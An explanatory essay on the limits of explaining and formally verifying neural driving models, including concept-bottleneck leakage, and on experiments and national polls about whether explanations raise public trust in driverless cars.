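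De Palma and colleagues therefore put such pixels in a separate group, "unknown", and let them vary in later tests as well. Counterexamples are easier to find when more pixels can change. The explanation for the smaller network then took 19 minutes and had 462 pixels, of which 210 had a counterexample and 252 were unknown. This is more useful, but a quarter of the picture is still undecided.

Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. One competition network classifies 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% are classified correctly and remain so if pixels change by up to two brightness levels. A network trained for changes of up to eight levels classifies only 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% have proofs. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly.

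### Rudin's alternative

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that engineers should build models people can follow instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong on some inputs. Rudin fears that such explanations prolong the use of black boxes where mistakes do serious harm. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate.

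Her argument about accuracy is most convincing when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A simple formula can then work well, and a doctor can check it. Individual pixels aren't meaningful in this way, so an interpretable driving model first has to turn them into something people can name.

Named inputs also make proofs easier. A neural additive model has a small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, as in the braking score $3p + s$. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that the number of verifier runs needed to explain such a model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and each run involves one small network. But a plain sum can't express "brake only if there is a pedestrian and the pedestrian is close". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* allows such combinations and still obtains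 proofs in practice, but shows that finding the smallest possible explanation becomes extremely hard in the worst case.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck model gets named features from a picture by splitting the network in two. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the parts as an encoder $g$, which predicts the concepts, and a head $h$, which uses them to predict the label:

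$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c).$$

In a driving model, the concepts might be "pedestrian ahead" and "wet road", and the label "brake". An engineer can read the predicted concepts, correct one by hand and see whether the decision changes. If the head uses only the concepts to predict the label, they are a faithful account of that step.

A concept can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the encoder gives "pedestrian ahead" a value of 0.90 on a dry road and 0.95 on a shiny one, and the head brakes above 0.92. The concept is correct both times, since any value above 0.5 counts as "yes", but the car brakes for the pedestrian only if the road is shiny. If the engineer sets the value to 1 by hand, the car brakes on both roads, so even this intervention doesn't reveal the fault. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation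 Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it predict "male". Such leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower the model's accuracy.

One form of leakage occurs when a predicted concept $\hat C$ carries more information about the label $Y$ than the concept's true value $C$ does. Formally, $I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average excess for four designs, each trained once: 0.052 for the ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two more elaborate designs, and only 0.002 for ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing because the decision hardly depends on them, and for the same reason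 they can't explain the decision.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage differently. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training pictures, so that the labels carried no information about the pictures, and retrained the models. A model that still classifies pictures well must be passing information through its concepts that the labels don't contain. The paper's own design showed no sign of this leakage, while an earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. Leakage is therefore avoidable, at least in tests of this kind.

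One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the head receives it, as the hard bottlenecks described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do. In the example, both values would become 1 and the car would brake on both roads. But the head can then use only the concepts someone has named. If no concept covers a ball rolling into the street, the car can't slow down for it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that predicting from the concepts alone can substantially lower accuracy, so some designs add a bypass that also gives the head unnamed information from the picture.

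### Detected objects and predicted paths

Driving software that shows its detected objects and their predicted paths resembles a concept bottleneck, with the objects as concepts. How much the display explains depends on what the planner receives. Uber's planner used the object list itself, so investigators could trace the late braking to the changing labels. In an integrated planner such as UniAD, the numbers passed between stages may contain information that the boxes on the screen don't show. Information can bypass the explanation in Alpamayo too, because its path also depends directly on the images.

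An engineer can test for a bypass by deleting a pedestrian from the list and leaving the camera images unchanged. If the planner uses only the list, it will plan as if nobody were there. If the car still brakes for the pedestrian, other information is reaching the planner. That information may make the car safer, but the list is then an incomplete explanation of the braking.

Engineers can also state formal requirements for a planner that receives only named objects. The networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions have five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so a requirement can refer to those quantities instead of pixels. Three verification programs settled all 186 properties, 47 of which were false. A verifier might similarly prove that a small planning network brakes whenever its list of objects includes a pedestrian in the car's path within a certain distance. But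 if the perception network left the pedestrian off the list, the planner could meet the requirement and still drive into them.

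## Do explanations raise public confidence in driverless cars?

Studies of driverless-car passengers mostly test short messages, spoken or written on the dashboard, that name an action and a reason for it. Passengers will probably never see an attribution map or a verifier's proof. In simulators, correct messages can raise trust a little, mainly when passengers hear them before the car acts. Wrong messages lower confidence much more, even if the car drives well. These results come from a few hundred volunteers. National surveys cover far more people, but the ones described below did not measure how explanations affect opinion.

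### A reason before the car acts

Koo and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2015, with a simulated car that was only partly automated. Before the car acted, drivers heard a message about the action (braking, for instance), the reason for it (an obstacle ahead), both, or neither. Du, Haspiel and colleagues report in *Look who's talking now* that drivers felt most positive when they heard only the reason. Hearing only the action made them less willing to accept the system than hearing nothing, and it led to the least safe driving. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt worse than those who heard nothing.

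In 2019 Du and colleagues tested timing, using a simulated car that did all the driving. Thirty-two people, 27 years old on average, sat in a real Nissan surrounded by screens at the University of Michigan. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, and in every drive the car had to deal with three surprises, such as a police car or a blocked road. The drives differed in their messages:

- None: the car acted in silence.
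- Before: seven seconds ahead of the action, a voice announced, for example, "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- After: a similar message followed within a second of the action.
- Permission: the voice gave the reason and asked for approval, and the car did nothing if the person refused.

Trust ratings were significantly higher for the drive with messages before the action than for each of the other three. But when Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for the "before" and "after" drives, trust did not differ significantly from the silent drive (p = 0.48, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). Anxiety and mental effort were much the same in all four drives.

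Du and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to come before the car acts, and earlier research fits this. Three studies found benefits when messages were given in advance. Körber and colleagues (2018) explained the car's behaviour only afterwards, and their participants felt they understood the car better but did not trust it significantly more.

A message that arrives a second late contains the same reason as an early one, so if only the early one raises trust, passengers may mainly value the seven seconds' notice. Testing a warning without a reason could have settled this, but Du and colleagues did not do so. Koo's messages about the action alone were such warnings, and they did badly, so the reason probably contributes something, at least for people who share the driving. In Du's study, the events on each drive could also explain the difference in trust, because each kind of message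 was paired with a different set of events. For example, the silent drive included a swerving vehicle, and the drive with advance messages did not.

Letting people veto the car's actions did not raise trust ratings above those for the silent drive. People also judged the car less intelligent when it asked for approval than when it only announced its plans. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they put the drive with the veto above both the silent drive and the one with late messages.

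Jin, Le and colleagues compared styles of wording in a larger online experiment, reported in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. They analysed responses from 270 people who watched short videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw one of these situations with no explanation, with a rational explanation and with an affective one, which appeals to feelings. The table gives the average change in ratings compared with no explanation.

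| Rating | Rational explanation | Affective explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.16 | +0.27 |
| Perceived risk | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Emotional experience | +0.19 | +0.37 |

All six changes are statistically significant, but each is only a fraction of a point on the rating scale. The effects did not depend on the situation, so explanations helped no more in emergency braking than in ordinary traffic. Affective wording did at least as well as rational wording on every measure. Some of the gain in trust may therefore have little to do with what passengers learn about the car.

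### Wrong messages about correct driving

Explanations can also be wrong, and passengers react strongly when they notice. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people videos from a driving simulator. Each person rated nine scenes in three versions. The car drove correctly in all three, and only its explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version named a cyclist instead of a pedestrian, and the third also named the wrong action, "merging right".

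| Rating, from 0 to 10 unless marked | Correct message | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking over | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People disliked wrong explanations, and they also rated the driving lower even though it had not changed. Confidence fell by about another 0.45 points if the action described in the message would have caused an accident, although the car never carried out that action.

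The effect on driving ratings, which Kaufman and colleagues call surprising, can reflect a sensible inference. A passenger who hears "cyclist" when a pedestrian is crossing may conclude that the car can't tell them apart, which could matter later in the trip. This reasoning works only if the message reflects what the driving network computed. Some driving models generate explanations that have little influence on the paths they plan. Passengers could then distrust a car that drives well because its explanation was wrong, or feel reassured about one that drives badly because its explanation was correct.

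The experiment probably exaggerates the effect an incorrect message would have on an ordinary ride. Participants saw each scene three times with only the message changing, which drew their attention to the message, whereas a passenger reading a book might not notice the mistake. Many participants were students, and their average age was under 24. Every version included a message, so the results don't show whether correct explanations are better than no explanation. Even with correct messages, participants would have preferred to take over driving in nearly two thirds of cases.

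### Vague messages that hide mistakes

One way to avoid wrong messages is to say less. At the University of Oxford, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this with 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Each person took three drives of about four minutes and heard a different kind of message in each:

- Vague: every traffic light was a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle", so no mistake by the car's perception system could show.
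- Specific, 5% wrong: one message in 22 contained a mistake, such as calling a car a van.
- Specific, 50% wrong: 12 messages in 24 contained a mistake, such as "moving because traffic light is switched off on my lane" when the light was green.

The researchers made all the mistakes harmless. The car obeyed the rules of the road and never hit anything. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

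| Rating | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Anxiety was significantly higher when half of the messages were wrong than in either of the other drives. The results did not support Omeiza and colleagues' expectation that people would feel safer with vague messages than with specific ones. One small mistake in 22 messages did no visible harm, so a manufacturer with a good perception system seems to risk little by giving specific messages. The experiment did not include a drive without messages, and 39 people are too few to rule out small effects.

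A manufacturer with a poor perception system has more reason to give passengers vague messages, and passengers couldn't tell from those messages whether the system was right 95% of the time or half the time. Omeiza and colleagues recommend adapting the level of detail to the audience, since developers and remote operators need to know about mistakes that might only frighten a passenger. That seems reasonable for harmless mistakes, but nobody can guarantee that confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist will stay harmless in a real car, so a passenger's anxiety may be justified.

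### Who wrote the explanations

These experiments mostly measured how people respond to explanations that researchers wrote. Du and colleagues used fixed announcements, and Kaufman and colleagues wrote both the correct and the wrong messages for their videos.

Omeiza and colleagues came closer to a computed explanation. They trained a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the car's action. They used a version of SHAP to find the features that mattered most to the prediction, and a template to turn those features into a sentence. When the tree predicted the wrong action, the software switched to fixed rules and the simulator's record of the scene. The researchers then edited the wording and timing by hand, and added the mistakes using published error rates for real detectors. The SHAP scores explained the tree, which was separate from the software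 driving the car.

So the experiments can show what well-written messages do for passengers, but not what messages from a real driving network would do. Those would contain mistakes, and the averages from Kaufman and colleagues give a rough idea of how many a car could afford. A wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.48 points compared with a correct one. Suppose that a correct message raises confidence by 0.3 points compared with silence, an effect that they did not measure. If a share $e$ of the messages give a wrong reason, the average gain is

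$$0.3 - 1.48\,e,$$

which reaches zero when about 20% of messages are wrong. Beyond that, passengers would have more confidence in a silent car. The Oxford results fit this rough estimate, since 5% of wrong messages did no visible harm and 50% did. A single alarming mistake could still have a lasting effect that such an average leaves out.

### Trust in good cars and bad ones

Higher trust is desirable only if the car deserves it. To find out whether explanations help people judge this, researchers would have to test them with a safe car and an unsafe one. Let $T$ be the average trust rating in each case. The effect on people's judgement is

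$$\Delta = \big(T_{\text{safe}} - T_{\text{unsafe}}\big)_{\text{with explanations}} - \big(T_{\text{safe}} - T_{\text{unsafe}}\big)_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose people rate the safe car 6 and the unsafe one 5 without explanations. If explanations raise the ratings to 7 and 6, average trust rises by a point, but $\Delta$ is 0 because people are no better at telling the cars apart. If the ratings become 6 and 3, average trust falls by a point, but $\Delta$ is 2. The second result would be much better for safety, though a company selling rides might prefer the first because average trust is higher.

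None of the passenger experiments compared safe and unsafe driving in this way. Du and colleagues programmed the car to respond reasonably to every event. Kaufman and colleagues dropped three of their 27 scenes from the analysis because the car had exceeded the speed limit, crossed the centre line or failed to give way properly. Ratings of those scenes might have shown whether a good explanation makes people overlook bad driving. Omeiza and colleagues varied the accuracy of the perception system, and passengers became more anxious when specific messages revealed many errors. This is some evidence that explanations can help people notice a problem, but the perception errors never affected the driving.

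Research on other kinds of software gives reasons for caution. Omeiza and colleagues cite work by Eiband and colleagues (2019), who found that placebo explanations, which give no real information, can have positive effects similar to those of real ones. Kaufman and colleagues cite Cabitza and colleagues, whose non-expert participants tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. Following a system that is wrong is called over-reliance, and Kaufman and colleagues report that explanations reduced it in some studies and increased it in others.

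In traffic, unlike in many other subjects, almost anyone can see whether a pedestrian or a cyclist is crossing. This probably explains why Kaufman's participants reacted to errors that Cabitza's missed. But passengers can check only whether a message matches the scene. If the car brakes for a shiny road and the message names a pedestrian who happens to be crossing, no passenger could tell that the pedestrian was not the car's real reason for braking. As a system gets better at describing the scene, passengers will see fewer mismatches that could alert them to such a fault.

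Bad driving seems to limit how much explanations raise trust. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which passengers found it hard to trust a car that drove poorly, even when it came with explanations meant to build trust. This wariness offers some protection against faults people can see during a ride, such as harsh braking, but much less against a car that drives smoothly for months and then fails to detect someone.

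### What the public thinks

Most people in recent surveys do not want to ride in a driverless car. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in one, whether or not they had before. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable.

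A second large survey, of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026, gave nearly the same result. According to Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, 25% would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone in a driverless car. Only 16% would feel comfortable sharing one with strangers, but that drop has more to do with the other passengers than with the technology. In a July 2025 poll of 1,542 adults, 56% said they were "not very likely" or "not likely at all" to try a driverless taxi if they had access to one, according to Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025).

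Attitudes in other countries are similar on average. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports answers from 29 countries to the question "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" On a scale from 0 to 10, 57% of people chose 0 to 3, which the researchers count as uncomfortable. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than average, and Americans were less comfortable. Across the report's three topics (driverless cars, robotic surgery and jobs), differences between countries explain only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the answers predate most robotaxi services.

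In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* asked how comfortable people were with self-driving cars, buses and trains. Britons were among the more wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were equal.

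### Seven years of American polls

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) tracks answers to the same survey questions over several years. The foundation is a research charity set up by AAA, the American motoring organisation. Around 2,000 people took part each year. They first watched a video about the levels of automation, from Level 0 (only warnings and momentary help) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself anywhere at any time). The analysis includes only licensed drivers who felt they had at least some understanding of the subject.

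The foundation asked how much people would trust each level of automation "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". Between 2019 and 2025, trust rose for Level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver remains in charge. Trust fell for Levels 4 and 5, in which the car drives itself. Comfort with Level 5 taxis also fell, but comfort with Level 5 trains rose.

The foundation also compared the answers that 316 people gave early and late in this period. Of those who at first preferred Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level, while nearly half of those who at first preferred Level 0 later chose a higher one. People who start at the top of a scale can only stay or move down, so the 57% figure doesn't necessarily show disappointment.

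AAA's yearly poll asks drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle, feel unsure or be afraid to ride in one. The table combines results from Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

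| Year of poll | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 63% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

AAA changed its method in 2020, so the first two figures are not directly comparable with the rest. The 2025 poll covered just over 1,000 drivers. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, which makes the margin on a difference between two polls nearly six, so the fall from 66% to 61% could be due to chance. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that the share who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13%. *More americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, although many are not ready to give up control completely. If opinion is improving, it is improving slowly from a low level.

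### What people worry about

In 2025 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked drivers to rate a list of possible concerns about Level 5 cars. Of those drivers, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions, 71.7% about the price, 68.1% about hacking and 61.4% about data privacy. The list also included losing control over the driving, but not decisions that nobody can explain, so the survey didn't measure how much people care about such decisions. Someone worried about malfunctions might find explanations reassuring, or might only want to know how often the car crashes.

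Some worries, such as job losses, are unrelated to how the car makes its decisions. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don’t Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that in a University of California San Diego survey of 4,631 American adults, about 85% believed driverless cars would lead to job losses, and nearly half thought they could widen the income gap. The survey dates from late 2021, but job losses are also what Britons fear most, according to Jervis's *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026).

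In January 2020, AAA asked 1,301 adults what they would like to see more information about, which is the closest any of these polls came to asking about explanations. According to AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), 57% chose legal responsibility for crashes, 51% laws to make the cars safe, 49% the risk of hacking, and 44% easy-to-understand information about how the cars will work. This last option covers general information about the technology, which is different from a reason for one particular action.

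AAA also asked what would make people feel safer:

- the ability to take over if something goes wrong (72%);
- a human backup driver (69%);
- knowing that the car had passed rigorous testing and inspections (47%);
- seeing or experiencing a demonstration first (42%).

Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's 2026 survey still wanted to be able to take over manually, and people who had already ridden in a driverless car wanted this just as much as others. A message on a dashboard can't satisfy that wish. Some reluctance might remain even if the cars were perfectly safe. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans found limited trust when respondents were told to assume complete safety.

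None of these surveys isolates the effect of explanations. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety showed its educational video to all its respondents, so there was no comparison group. *Users' Understanding of Automated Vehicles and Perception to Improve Traffic Safety* (Kim, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier survey by the foundation, in which trust in highly automated cars was higher among people who understood the technology better and had more experience with it. That may be because people who already like the idea of driverless cars read more about them.

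A national survey could include a proper experiment. Pollsters could divide respondents at random into four groups and show them a safe or an unsafe car, with or without explanations. Suppose that trust ratings have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point, and that the pollsters want an 80% chance of detecting a change $\Delta$ of 0.27 in the gap between the two cars. The number of people in each group would have to be

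$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 430,$$

or about 1,720 in all. Both of the large American surveys of early 2026 had several times as many respondents.

### Does riding in one change people's minds?

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40% of past riders would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of others. Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap, with 72% of past riders and 21% of others at least somewhat comfortable riding alone. They call experience the strongest predictor of comfort.

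Having ridden in a driverless taxi may predict comfort without causing it, because people who are already comfortable are more likely to order one. By Pew's figures, about 2% of all adults are very comfortable and have ridden (40% of the 5% who have ridden), and nearly 5% are very comfortable but have not (5% of the 93% who haven't ridden). If riding changed nobody's mind, about three in ten of the very comfortable people would have chosen to ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. That difference is large but believable, since few people who dread a driverless taxi will get into one. Riding may well reassure people, but researchers would need to ask the same people before and after their first ride to find out by how much.

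Riding is also poor evidence of safety. Imagine a car with 100 times the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and a passenger who takes a thousand rides of five miles each. The chance that all of them pass without a death is

$$e^{-5{,}000 \,\times\, 1.09 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 99.5\%.$$

The passenger would almost certainly come to feel comfortable in an extremely dangerous car. Crash records from a whole fleet are much better evidence, but these surveys don't show whether publishing them changes opinion. Beliefs about safety and feelings of comfort can certainly come apart. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars, yet they tend to believe that such cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

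### Crashes, and what companies say about them

Well-publicised crashes may frighten people more than good safety records reassure them, but the polls only weakly support this. AAA (2019) noted that fear was about as high as in April 2018, soon after the fatal Uber crash and other incidents. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped opinion more recently. Neither organisation directly tested the effect of news reports.

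A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 badly damaged the reputation for openness of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether Cruise had told officials plainly about the dragging. An independent report found that the company had not been suitably transparent in the investigations, according to IoT World Today's *AAA Survey Finds Drivers Don’t Trust Self-Driving Vehicles*.

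AAA's national polls show no clear effect from the crash. The share of respondents who were afraid had risen from 55% to 68% in the poll before it, and was 66% in the poll after it. A yearly national poll could easily miss a shorter reaction, or a strong one in San Francisco, and fear might have fallen further without the crash.

An explanation of the network could have helped engineers find out why the taxi moved off again with a person underneath. But officials first needed to know that it had done so, and Cruise could have told them that without explaining any of its software's outputs. A company can be open or evasive about crashes whether or not anyone can explain its network's decisions. People who want to know who is responsible for crashes, or whether the cars have passed rigorous tests, are asking for facts about the company and its record, which an explanation of the network's reasoning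 would not supply.
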